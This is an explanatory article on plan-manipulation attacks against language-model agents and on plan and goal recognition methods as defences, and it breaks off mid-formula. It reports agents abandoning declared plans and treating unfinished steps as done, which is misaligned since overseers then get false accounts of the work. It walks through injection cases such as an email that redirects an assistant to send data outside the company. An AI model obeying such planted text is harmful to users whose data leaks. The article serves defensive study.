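# Manipulating an AI Agent's Plan: What Plan Recognition, Goal Recognition Design and Deceptive Planning Offer as Defences

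## Plans, planners and the point of attack

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions. Today it is usually a language model with memory and access to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. To fulfil a request, the agent forms a plan, an ordered list of steps meant to reach a goal. Plan manipulation is an attack that changes those steps without changing the user's request. Most work on such attacks dates from 2025 and 2026. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied planning for much longer, and since the 1980s they have also studied how to infer an agent's goal from its actions.

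*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the manager. The sensible plan is to search the mailbox, read the relevant messages, write the summary and send it. But an outsider has sent the worker an email with an instruction hidden in it. After reading that email, the assistant sends a message from the worker's mailbox to an outside address. The attack changes the steps the assistant takes, but the worker's request remains unchanged in the conversation and the manager may still receive the summary.

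### Classical planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that generates sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Classical planning is its simplest and best-studied form. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists the four assumptions of classical planning: only the agent's actions change the world, every action has a predictable outcome, the whole state of the world is visible, and states and actions are discrete. The usual notation descends from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971.

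In STRIPS a state is a set of facts, the ones true at that moment. An action has a precondition (the facts that must hold before the agent can take it), a list of facts it adds, a list of facts it deletes, and a cost. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) defines the result of taking action a in state s as

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

γ removes the facts on the action's delete list from the state, then adds the facts on its add list. It has no value where the precondition fails, so the University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* call it a partial function. The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A classical planner searches for a plan, and an optimal planner finds one with the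 lowest cost.

Planners of this kind commonly read their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file defines the available actions and the kinds of facts. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Because the goal is specified separately, an attacker cannot turn an entry in the initial state into a goal, however it is worded. False entries can still do damage, since the planner will base its plan on them.

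A language model that produces a plan is a learned planner. It has no explicit model of actions and their effects to search. Lack of skill is no longer the main objection to planning this way. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that in two years such models went from failing the simplest planning tasks to matching strong classical planners at finding valid plans. They did worse when the researchers obscured the names of actions and facts. Changing names doesn't affect a classical planner, so wording can influence a learned planner in a way it can't influence a classical one.

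### The agent loop

Most language-model agents run in a loop, which Costa and colleagues describe. The conversation starts with the developer's general instructions and the user's request. The surrounding program sends these to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. The program determines whether the call goes ahead. If it does, the program appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

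Within the loop, the planner chooses the steps and the executor carries them out, but agents differ in how far they separate these two functions. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied two web-browsing agents that differ in this respect. In Browser-use, a controller picks only the next step, based on the user's goal and the record so far, so the whole plan is never written down. In Agent-E, a planning component writes an ordered list of subtasks and a second component carries them out in the browser. After every step, the planning component checks progress against the list and revises the list if necessary.

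Memory stores information that the model does not retain between queries. It may last only for the current session, or it may persist for months and bring old material into new tasks. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool results typically enter the agent's context alongside everything else, with no explicit mark of how far to trust them.

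Where a written plan exists, it is usually just more text in the model's context. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes it as a natural-language string that shapes behaviour but that no external mechanism enforces. The paper compares declared plans with the actions that followed and reports that in 56 execution records, 38.1% of the total, the agent stopped early and treated the remaining steps as done. In one, the first search failed, and the agent named a chemical compound without retrieving anything and skipped steps two to six. The failed search seems to have been enough to cause this without an attack, so the figure measures how often agents abandon their plans rather than how often attackers succeed.

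### What the attacker can change

The loop can be put in one line. Let g be the goal in the user's request, c everything else the planner reads, and F the planner:

π = F(g, c)

where π is the resulting plan. Patlan and colleagues, whose notation counts the user's prompt as part of the context, divide the rest into external data such as web pages and tool results, fixed knowledge, the history of the interaction and, for agents like Agent-E, the stored plan itself. An attacker who cannot alter g can still replace c with a doctored version c*. Whenever the planner's output depends on the part that changed, F(g, c*) can differ from F(g, c), and the request gives no sign of it.

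How hard it is to manipulate an agent's context depends on which part the attacker targets. External data is easy to manipulate, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. To alter the history or the stored plan, an attacker needs some access to where the agent keeps them. Patlan and colleagues list insecure storage on the user's device, third-party cloud services and compromised browser extensions as realistic routes, and cite a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that exposed chat contexts and access tokens.

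One answer would be a planner that ignores c. Gong and Deng (2026) come close to this in *PlanGuard*. They model the agent's actions as a function of the user's instruction and the tool set alone, and hold that external content should not influence the agent's decisions in benign use. This roughly works for the emailed summary, which takes the same few steps whatever the emails contain. It fails for another request that Costa and colleagues discuss, to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, because the agent has to read the list before it can know which tools to call. They call such tasks data dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final response solves the task for every possible content of the data. The agent needs context to influence its plan in these tasks, so a defence has to separate good influence from bad.

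Language models add a difficulty that PDDL does not have, because the program feeds the whole conversation to the model as one string, and g and c are both parts of that string. Gong and Deng write the instructions that drive the agent as the union of the user's instructions and any the attacker has planted. Chu calls the underlying fault principal trust inversion. The environment ought to rank last among the sources an agent obeys, below developer, operator and user, but most implementations implicitly give its contents high trust. The model may therefore treat planted text as a further goal, or as information about how to reach the goal it already has.

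### An instruction, an argument or a plan

Discussions of agent security often run together three things that call for different checks.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent acts on them as if they came from its user. When the text arrives through a document, an email or a web page, this is called indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection refers to the method of attack, whatever its effect. The injected text may produce only a false or offensive answer, a case that Gong and Deng set aside to concentrate on unauthorised tool calls.

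An attack can alter an argument, so that the agent calls the right tool but passes it the wrong value. In Gong and Deng's example, the user asks for the deletion of a temporary folder, and the agent calls the deletion tool on a system directory. They distinguish this from calling a tool the request never implied, such as sending an email when the user asked only for a summary. Comparing the tool's name with the request catches the email but not the deletion. To catch the deletion, somebody has to judge whether the value fits what the user meant.

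Altering the plan means adding, dropping, replacing or reordering steps. Chu defines planning manipulation as feeding false premises into the agent's context or reasoning so that it forms a plan that serves the attacker while appearing to serve the user. Each action can look harmless even though the sequence does harm. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) describes a hiring task in which the agent identifies the job's requirements, extracts the applicant's qualifications, compares the two and makes a recommendation. If something in the applicant's file leads the agent to skip the comparison, the remaining steps are all ones a recruiter would expect, so a monitor that examines one tool call at a time has no reason to flag any of them.

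Planning manipulation overlaps with other kinds of attack. In Chu's example, an agent asked to summarise an email thread also forwards it to all contacts, because a retrieved email contained an instruction to do so. Prompt injection changes the plan here, and the result counts as a call to an unrelated tool in Gong and Deng's scheme. An attacker can also change a plan without injecting an instruction, by supplying a false statement of fact or tampering directly with the stored plan. Filters that look for instructions in incoming text are poorly suited to catching either.

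### The industry's name for the risk

The security industry calls most of this "agent goal hijack". The term comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses many companies use as a checklist. In December 2025 it released its first top ten for AI agents, and the first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the example of EchoLeak, an attack that used an email to extract data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant in which "a small planted instruction can flip the entire plan": the user asks for a summary of an email thread, and the agent ends up sending earlier messages and attachments outside the company.

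The category is wider than plan manipulation, and its name doesn't quite fit plan manipulation. It covers attacks that give the agent a new objective as well as attacks that change only the route; TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises it as malicious content altering an agent's "objectives or decision path". One of Sotiropoulos's slides still uses the name "Agent Behavior Hijack", which better suits attacks that change only the route. Some plan manipulation also falls outside the category. Manipulating which tools the agent chooses, or the arguments it gives them, belongs to ASI02, on tool misuse, and tampering with stored context belongs to ASI06, on memory poisoning. A companion document, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes the mechanism more closely. Under goal manipulation, it distinguishes direct plan injection, where the attacker tells the agent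 to chain tools for a different end, from indirect plan injection, where the attacker uses a crafted tool output. In gradual plan injection, the attacker adds small sub-goals until the agent has drifted from its task while its reasoning still looks sound.

### Four roles and a small example

The user makes a genuine request, and the planner turns it into steps. An attacker cannot change the request but can change some of what the planner reads. An observer, who may be a person or a program, watches the agent's actions and tries to infer its goal. Since 2009, researchers have developed ways to do this by comparing how efficiently the actions would achieve each possible goal.

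The office case reduces to a planning task small enough to check by hand. The user wants an assistant to send a report to the manager (goal U), and the attacker wants the report sent outside the company (goal A). The assistant must search before it can read, read before it can summarise, and summarise before it can send. How it reads the report determines who may receive the result. `read_any` permits sending both inside and outside the company. `read_int` permits sending inside only and `read_ext` outside only, and each of these two cancels the other permission and any existing summary.

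| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | none | found | nothing |
| `read_any` | found | text, may send inside, may send outside | nothing |
| `read_int` | found | text, may send inside | may send outside, summary |
| `read_ext` | found | text, may send outside | may send inside, summary |
| `summarise` | text | summary | nothing |
| `send_int` | summary, may send inside | sent inside (goal U) | nothing |
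| `send_ext` | summary, may send outside | sent outside (goal A) | nothing |

Every action costs 1, and at the start none of the facts holds. Each goal then takes four steps at best, and each has two cheapest plans:

- Goal U: `search`, then `read_any` or `read_int`, then `summarise`, then `send_int`.
- Goal A: `search`, then `read_any` or `read_ext`, then `summarise`, then `send_ext`.

An attacker who also wants the manager to receive the report, so that nobody notices anything missing, needs a five-step plan: `search`, `read_any`, `summarise` and both sends.

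A real mail tool would probably have one send action with the recipient as an argument. Splitting it into two actions, one for each recipient, makes a changed recipient appear as a changed step. Classical planners do the same when they replace the variables in a general action with particular objects. Whether an attack counts as altering an argument or the plan therefore depends partly on how finely the description divides the actions.

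In the same example, an attacker can also change the plan without changing the goal. Suppose a document in the search results falsely claims that an office rule requires reports to go to an outside reviewer before they go to the manager. A planner that accepts the rule will treat "sent outside" as a further precondition of `send_int`. Its optimal plan for U is now `search`, `read_any`, `summarise`, `send_ext`, `send_int`. This plan still achieves what the user asked for, but `send_ext` delivers the report to the attacker.

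The second action determines how early the observer can start to tell U from A. If the assistant uses `read_any`, the shortest plans for U and A share their first three actions and differ only in the final send. If it uses `read_int`, sending the report outside would take at least five steps instead of four, which is already some evidence for U.

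## 1986–2012: recognising the plans of hostile agents

In plan recognition, an observer sees some of an agent's actions and infers the goal and the plan behind them. Early researchers mostly wanted programs that could follow a story, understand a speaker or help a computer user. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished intended recognition, in which the agent acts to make its purpose clear, from keyhole recognition, in which the agent acts without regard to the observer. An intruder in a computer network fits neither description, because the intruder tries to hide the plan from the observer.

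### As few goals as possible

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a theory of plan recognition that shaped nearly all later work on the subject. They defined plan recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level goals that explains every observed action. Their observer relies on a plan library, a stored list of the steps an agent can take to reach each known goal.

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives an example with four goals. Hiking involves going to the woods, and hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves going to a bank. An observer who has a library of these plans sees someone get a gun. According to the library, bank robbers get guns, but it doesn't follow that people who get guns rob banks. To narrow down the person's goal,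 the observer must also assume that the library is complete and that every action belongs to some goal in it. The person must then be hunting or robbing a bank.

Next the person goes to a bank. Robbery explains both actions with one goal, while the innocent explanation needs two, hunting and cashing a cheque. Kautz assumes that the agent has as few goals as possible, and robbery then follows by ordinary logic. If the observer knows that no robbery is under way, the conclusion changes to hunting and cashing a cheque. When several explanations tie for the fewest goals, the observer concludes only what they have in common. In the office example, an observer who has seen `search`, `read_any` and `summarise` can conclude only that the assistant is pursuing U or A.

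Kautz recognised that complete knowledge was a strong assumption but kept it because an observer who considered plans outside the library could build an infinite number of them by chaining preconditions and effects. The theory therefore suits stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of reaching a goal.

Counting goals also ignores how common each goal is. Suppose that on a given day one person in a hundred goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cheque-cashing are independent, one person in a thousand does both, which makes the innocent explanation a thousand times likelier than the robbery. Kautz conceded that a probabilistic approach handles such differences better. It uses Bayes' rule:

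P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses a knowledge base to construct a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies, and evaluates it to find the most probable plans. Even when all goals are equally likely, this method favours explanations with fewer goals, because each extra goal multiplies the explanation's probability by a number below one. But the observer has to estimate the goals' prior probabilities, meaning how likely they are before any actions are observed, and attacks are rare enough that records give little guidance.

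### Following a plan as it unfolds

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first presented in 1999) bases plan recognition on a model of how an agent carries out a plan. The agent adopts some goals and chooses a method for each. At any moment it has a pending set, the actions whose predecessors in the method it has already completed. When it performs an action from this set, that action is removed and any actions it has made possible are added. The model requires the probabilities that the agent adopts a given goal, chooses a given method and picks a given action from the pending set. To recognise a plan, the observer steps through the observed actions, works out which pending sets could have produced them, and adds up the probabilities of the goals behind each.

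Because the model follows events in order, an observer can learn from an action the agent hasn't taken. In an example set on a space station, an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. Those two steps complete one method of increasing the power supply, but they are also the first two of three steps for raising the oxygen level. The third is to start the oxygen generator. The operator turns to the temperature controls instead, which suggests that the goal was to increase power.

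| Latest action seen | Probability of "more power" | Probability of "more oxygen" |
|---|---|---|
| Start the generator | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raise the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The figures in a row can add up to more than 1 because the operator may have both goals. Each action other than the missing third step makes it less likely that the operator ever meant to take that step. This inference depends on the observer seeing every action. If the operator could start the oxygen generator unseen, the absence of that action from the record would be much weaker evidence.

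### Hidden steps

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, dropped the assumption that the observer sees every action. Their example is a simplified network intrusion, with a library of three goals:

- Theft: `recon` (scan the system for weaknesses), `break-in`, `gain-root` (obtain full control of the machine), `steal` (copy the data out) and `clean` (remove the traces).
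- Vandalism: `recon`, `break-in`, `mod-webpage` (deface a web page) and `clean`.
- Information gathering, which also involves `recon`.

The library fixes part of the order of an attack's steps. For instance, an intruder has to break in before gaining root but can clean up at any point after the break-in.

The observer can detect a hidden action in two ways. One is to see what Geib and Goldman call an unenabled action, one that appears without its predecessors. If the observer sees only `gain-root` and then `mod-webpage`, it must have missed at least one `recon` and one `break-in`. No single goal contains both observed actions, so the intruder is very probably pursuing both theft and vandalism. Similarly, in the office example, an observer who sees `search` and then `send_ext` knows that the assistant has also read the report, with `read_any` or `read_ext`, and summarised it.

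The other clue is a change in the state of the world. An intruder may hide the cleaning up, but the observer can still see that the event logs are gone. If the observer sees `recon`, `break-in` and then a report of deleted logs, an unseen `clean` must have happened between the break-in and the report. Earlier recognisers ignored such reports, which add nothing when the observer has a full record of the actions. The method requires exactly one report per change, because it would count a second report of the same deletion as another deletion. Geib and Goldman suggest filtering out sensors that repeat their reports.

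Their algorithm combines these clues by inserting hypothetical hidden actions, up to a fixed maximum, into the ordered observations to form complete execution traces. It discards any trace that omits an observed action or breaks the order set by the observations or the library. It finds the pending sets and the goals that fit each remaining trace, and then computes a probability for each goal.

In their worked case there are two observations, `break-in` and deleted logs, and the intruder may have taken up to three hidden actions. Two of these are forced: a `recon` before the break-in, and a `clean` before the report of the deleted logs. The third is optional. The algorithm finds nine traces:

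| Number of traces | Hidden actions | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `recon`, `clean` | theft or vandalism |
| 4 | `recon`, `clean`, a second `recon` | two goals at once |
| 2 | `recon`, `clean`, `gain-root` | theft |
| 2 | `recon`, `clean`, `mod-webpage` | vandalism |

Within each group that has more than one trace, the traces differ only in where the third hidden action falls. Theft and vandalism have the same number of explanations, and nothing about the situation favours either, so the algorithm rates them equally likely. It rates combinations with information gathering much less likely. The observer has reconstructed two unseen steps but still can't tell what the intruder wants, because every step known for certain belongs to both recipes. Seeing either `gain-root` or `mod-webpage` once would break the tie.

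The observer can also use the limit on hidden actions to work out how far the attack can have gone. If the intruder can hide at most two actions and the observer has seen only `break-in`, the intruder has taken at most three steps. `steal` is the fourth step of the theft recipe, so the intruder can't have stolen the data yet. In practice, no defender knows such a limit. Geib and Goldman proposed raising it step by step or replacing it with a probability distribution, and left the choice to future work.

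They also assumed that every observation was true and in the right order. They admitted that this is doubtful with a hostile agent, and gave the example of a report of massing troops, which an army would verify before drawing conclusions. They thought a standard model of noisy observations would be easy to add. Such a model covers random sensor errors, but an intruder who forges log entries chooses the errors. Their third assumption was that the library contained every plan the agent might follow, so the algorithm cannot correctly explain an attack that follows no stored recipe.

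In 2004 Qin and Lee, in *Attack Plan Recognition and Prediction Using Causal Networks*, argued that nobody can assume a library of network attacks is complete. To cover more attacks, they stored broad classes, such as exploiting a server's vulnerability, instead of specific exploits. They then converted these attack plans into a Bayesian network. On test data from DARPA, the US military's research agency, the estimated probability that the attacker would steal and export confidential data rose from 0.56 after the first alert to 0.81 after the fifth. A strategy outside all the classes still needed a human expert, and Qin and Lee left open how to tell a deceptive plan from the attacker's real goal.

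### A library of normal behaviour

Defenders who can't list the attacks may still be able to list what ordinary people do. *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, combines two components they first presented in 2005 and 2007. One flags behaviour that fits no known plan, and the other checks the plans that do fit for danger.

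The first component, Symbolic Behavior Recognition (SBR), checks whether the plan library can explain what the observer has seen. It matches each observation to individual plan steps, marks those steps with the time, and passes the marks up to the larger plans that contain them. It discards any plan that fits the latest observation but not the earlier ones. If no plan is left, SBR reports an anomaly. SBR is fast because it doesn't calculate which explanation is most likely.

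Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested SBR on the paths of people walking, using a library learned only from normal paths. For one experiment, they took three paths from hand-labelled video and made 100 versions of each, adding random error to imitate a real tracking system. One path was normal, one curved away from it near the end, and one made a U-turn. The learning program divided the floor into squares, and a setting for how far neighbouring squares overlapped controlled how much deviation SBR tolerated. At settings from 11 to 15 centimetres, SBR flagged every path that curved away and none of the normal ones. At 15 centimetres, it caught every U-turn within about 2.5 seconds.

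These scores don't measure when SBR raised the alarm. At settings below 12, it did so, on average, before the walker had left the normal path, so some of its correct answers were lucky. The best setting for timing was 16, where 1% of alarms came too early and 1% too late. In a further test on 164 normal paths from a commercial tracking system, SBR wrongly flagged an average of 2.375%. The researchers had only two abnormal paths from that system, a U-turn and a person standing still for too long, and SBR caught both.

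SBR can't help when a dangerous act is also an ordinary one. Passengers put suitcases down in airports all the time, so the library has to include that act. The second component, Utility-based Plan Recognition (UPR), ranks the explanations that SBR lets through by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would mean for the observer if true.

In their airport example, a passenger stops and bends down, and the observer can't see whether there is a suitcase. The passenger is equally likely to have been carrying one or not. A passenger with a suitcase puts it down with probability 0.2, and one without a suitcase picks one up with probability 0.3. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.4 for putting down and 0.6 for picking up. A recogniser that ranks by likelihood therefore reports a pick-up. UPR assigns a cost of 10 to putting a suitcase down and 0 to picking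 one up, so the expected costs are 4 and 0, and it reports the possible abandoned suitcase.

An earlier program for simulated air combat, RESC, always chose the worst-case interpretation of an opponent's ambiguous move, whereas UPR can dismiss a dangerous explanation if it is improbable enough. UPR can also add up costs over time, which helps it detect behaviour that becomes dangerous only when repeated. In a simulation of 100 drivers who zigzagged between lanes and 100 who drove safely, a threshold of 50 on the accumulated cost caught all the dangerous drivers and cleared 99% of the safe ones. The researchers set the costs themselves and generated both kinds of driver, so the test shows that the calculation works when the costs are right, but not how to choose them for a real system.

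The combined system still needs a complete library, though now of normal behaviour, and gaps in it cause false alarms rather than the missed attacks caused by gaps in an attack library. Anyone who builds a detector for language-model agents has to choose between the same two kinds of error. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also considered only adversaries who don't know, or don't care, that someone is watching. An adversary who knows may fake innocent behaviour, so the observer can no longer use it to rule anything out.

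### Recognition as a game

By 2012 several recognisers could handle missing observations, but they assumed the gaps were accidental. In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, Lisý, Píbil and colleagues modelled an attacker who chooses steps because they are hard to see. The attacker and the observer play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each step the attacker takes an action while the observer chooses a sensor setting. A table for each setting gives the probability of each possible report, given the attacker's actual action. Neither player sees the other's choices, and the attacker doesn't learn what the sensor reported.

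The attacker's payoff at the end is

u = g(π) / (1 + k)

where π is the plan, g(π) is its value if nobody notices anything, and k is the number of steps the observer identified correctly. A plan worth 86 brings the attacker 86 if it goes unseen, 43 if the observer identifies one step and about 29 if the observer identifies two. The attacker may therefore prefer a less valuable plan that is harder to see.

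The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. These strategies usually involve chance. For example, if two plans are about equally good and a different sensor setting catches each one, the attacker should choose between them at random. The equilibrium also gives the probability that a rational attacker will pick each plan, which Bayesian recognition needs as its prior.

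Lisý and colleagues show the difference with three plans, A, B and C, that are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the attacker. Based on the observations alone, the plans have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A conventional recogniser selects C. So does an earlier method that multiplies each probability by the plan's value to the attacker, which gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. But a rational attacker would never choose C when A and B are worth more, so Lisý and colleagues rule it out and select B, the more probable of the other two. This result depends on the observer knowing the attacker's preferences. If C is actually worth 10 to this attacker, the observer will exclude the right answer regardless of the observations.

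The game is too large to solve exactly. With five choices for each player and ten moves, the full game tree has more than 10²⁰ nodes. Lisý and colleagues replaced it with two smaller trees, one for each player, based on what that player can know. The attacker's tree has fewer than 10⁷ nodes and the observer's fewer than 10¹⁴. Their algorithm samples both trees together by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many games and gradually concentrates on the better moves. In each round it selects a plan for the attacker and a series of sensor settings for the observer, draws the sensor reports at random from the tables, computes the payoff, and updates the statistics in both trees. During a real attack, the observer keeps a list of the attacker's most probable positions, revises it by Bayes' rule after every report, and runs the search again from the revised list.

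They tested the algorithm on a simplified network with 12 attack actions, which combine into more than 150,000 plans. The observer had three sensor settings, suited to attacks that generate high, medium and low volumes of traffic, which identified those attacks 90%, 60% and 30% of the time respectively. Over 200 runs on each of five plans, the algorithm ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs, and its median rank was fifth. Guessing the same one of the five plans every time would have been right in 20% of runs. The algorithm also kept the attacker's payoff well below what random or fixed sensor settings allowed, and did nearly as well as the best settings chosen in hindsight.

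The test favoured the observer because Lisý and colleagues took the five plans from their own algorithm's solution, so the simulated attackers reasoned much as the observer expected. The observer did best against the two plans that the algorithm had sampled most often and worst against the one it had sampled least, which suggests that a less predictable attacker would do better. The model also assumes that both players know the whole game, including the value of every plan and the accuracy of every sensor. Lisý and colleagues had not fully proved that their search converges to the equilibrium. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka objected that the model skips a central difficulty of plan recognition, matching raw observations to plans, because each sensor report already names an action.

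The attacker in this game can exploit the sensors' weaknesses but can't forge a report, and must choose from plans the observer also knows. Every revision since 1986 had therefore kept the plan library, which is incomplete and can also become very large. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially when the hierarchies of actions are complex. The efficiency-based methods that researchers have developed since 2009 don't need a plan library.

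## From 2009: inferring a goal from the cost of actions

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. The observer has a list of possible goals and a STRIPS model of the available actions, which the planner uses to compute plans for each goal when they are needed. The observer then checks how well the agent's actions fit the lowest-cost plans for each goal.

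Inferring a goal from the cost of actions relies on the optimality assumption, that an agent follows a plan with the lowest total cost, or close to it. The 2009 method applies this assumption strictly, so a goal remains possible only if at least one of its optimal plans contains all the observed actions in the observed order. The plan may include other actions in between, so the observer doesn't need to see every action.

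To test a goal, the method adds a marker fact to the planning task for each observed action. A marker becomes true only when the agent takes that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal alone, then of reaching it with every marker true. If the two costs are equal, the observed actions add no cost and the goal stays on the list.

In one test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 words. After seeing a tenth of the agent's actions, an observer could narrow the goal to about ten words on average. That fell to fewer than four words after 30% of the actions and to 1.2 after the whole plan. Exact costs took a long time to compute. An approximate version, using a planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan, ran at least fifty times faster on this task but ruled out fewer wrong words. Researchers still use the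 2009 definition of the problem, for example in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026).

Under this definition, a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner pointed out that their method filters goals without ranking them, and suggested using the extra cost as a weight.

### Turning extra cost into a probability

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) put this suggestion into practice. Its first example is an agent that crosses a grid towards one of six goals without taking a shortest path. No optimal plan for any goal fits the whole walk, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The 2010 method keeps them and updates their probabilities as the agent moves. The true goal isn't among the most probable early in the walk, but after the eleventh step it is clearly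 the most probable.

For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner computes two costs. One, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order. The other, c(G, not O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood of the observations depends on the difference:

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G, O)))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the goal's prior probability. Each goal requires solving two planning problems, but any classical planner can do this without modification.

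The rationality parameter β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer lower-cost plans. The formula comes from a model in which a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−β × cost). At β = 1, a plan with one unnecessary step is 37% as likely as the lowest-cost plan, and at β = 5 it is 0.7% as likely. When β is close to zero, cost hardly affects a plan's probability, so the observer can infer almost nothing about the goal from the observations.

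The formula also uses only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for best, and only one contains the observed actions. The agent should be three times as likely to avoid those actions as to take them, but the formula gives the two equal probability. Ramírez and Geffner accepted this as an approximation that works when the best plans are much more likely than the rest.

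Comparing against plans that avoid the observed actions favours goals that made those actions necessary. Suppose an agent can't move diagonally, and its first step is straight up. One goal is directly above it, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. The step fits a cheapest path to all three, but the agent could reach the left and right goals at the same cost by moving sideways first, so the goal directly above becomes the most probable. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that the comparison matters only in cases of this kind. In all others, the observer can replace c(G, not O) with c(G), the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind, and get the same result. In their route-planning tests, using c(G) took less than half the time.

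Ramírez and Geffner also tested their method on network intrusion, using a plan library that Geib and Goldman had published in 2002. They converted this library into a planning task with nine actions on each of up to 20 machines. The observer had to choose from an average of 15 goals, which combined up to three attacks on three servers. When the observer had seen a tenth of the intruder's actions, the true goal was always among the most probable, usually alone or tied with one other. After half of the actions, the method always singled it out. A fast, greedy planner did almost as well in under six seconds per problem. But the intruders followed optimal plans and did not try to hide.

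### Counting landmarks

Computing each cost in these formulas requires solving a planning problem. Even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid computing costs by looking for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal.

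Finding all the landmarks is also PSPACE-complete, so they use a fast algorithm that finds some of them. It works backwards from the goal. If all the actions that produce a known landmark share a precondition, that precondition is a candidate. The algorithm then removes all actions that produce the candidate and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified task where actions delete nothing. If it isn't, the candidate is a landmark.

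The observer marks a landmark as achieved when it appears in the preconditions or added facts of an observed action, or was true at the start. It also marks any landmarks that must have come earlier, which fills in some of the unseen steps. The score of a goal G made up of several required facts g is

h(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ (achieved landmarks of g / all landmarks of g)

where the sum runs over the facts in G and |G| is their number. The method returns the goal with the highest score, together with any others within a chosen margin of it.

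The example again uses blocks, with RED, BED and SAD as the possible words. The observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D. RED requires four facts, and the agent has achieved 1/1, 3/3, 1/3 and 1/3 of their landmarks, so RED scores the average, about 0.67. BED scores 0.54 and SAD 0.58. A second scoring rule divides each landmark's weight by the number of goals that share it. RED then scores 0.58, BED 0.42 and SAD 0.44, which widens RED's lead.

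In tests on 15 planning domains, Pereira and colleagues' method matched and often exceeded the accuracy of cost-based methods in much less time. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues proposed a method that falls between the two approaches. It estimates how often each action must occur, ignoring order, to get a lower limit on the cost of a plan that fits the observations.

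If the record of actions is complete and accurate, the true goal always has the highest landmark score, although other goals may tie with it. The proof excludes cases in which one possible goal contains another, but plan manipulation can produce such a case. If the attacker also lets the agent finish the user's task, the attacker's goal contains the user's goal, and the user's goal can reach a full score while the attack is still under way.

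### Lowering confidence when behaviour fits no goal

An agent that wastes steps may be confused or trying to mislead the observer. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, wanted a recogniser that becomes less certain in such cases. This is difficult because the observer doesn't know the true goal, and actions that suit one goal look wasteful for the others. In their cooking example, the possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes doesn't help with the eggs, but it makes sense for someone who wants potatoes. Heating the oven doesn't help with any of the three, so the observer can call it irrational without knowing what the cook wants.

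Masters and Sardina's rationality measure looks for the goal that makes the behaviour seem most efficient:

R(O) = the largest value of c(G) / c(G, O) over all goals G

The measure is 1 if the actions fit a cheapest plan for at least one goal, and it falls as they become wasteful for every goal. It then sets β:

β = R(O)^γ

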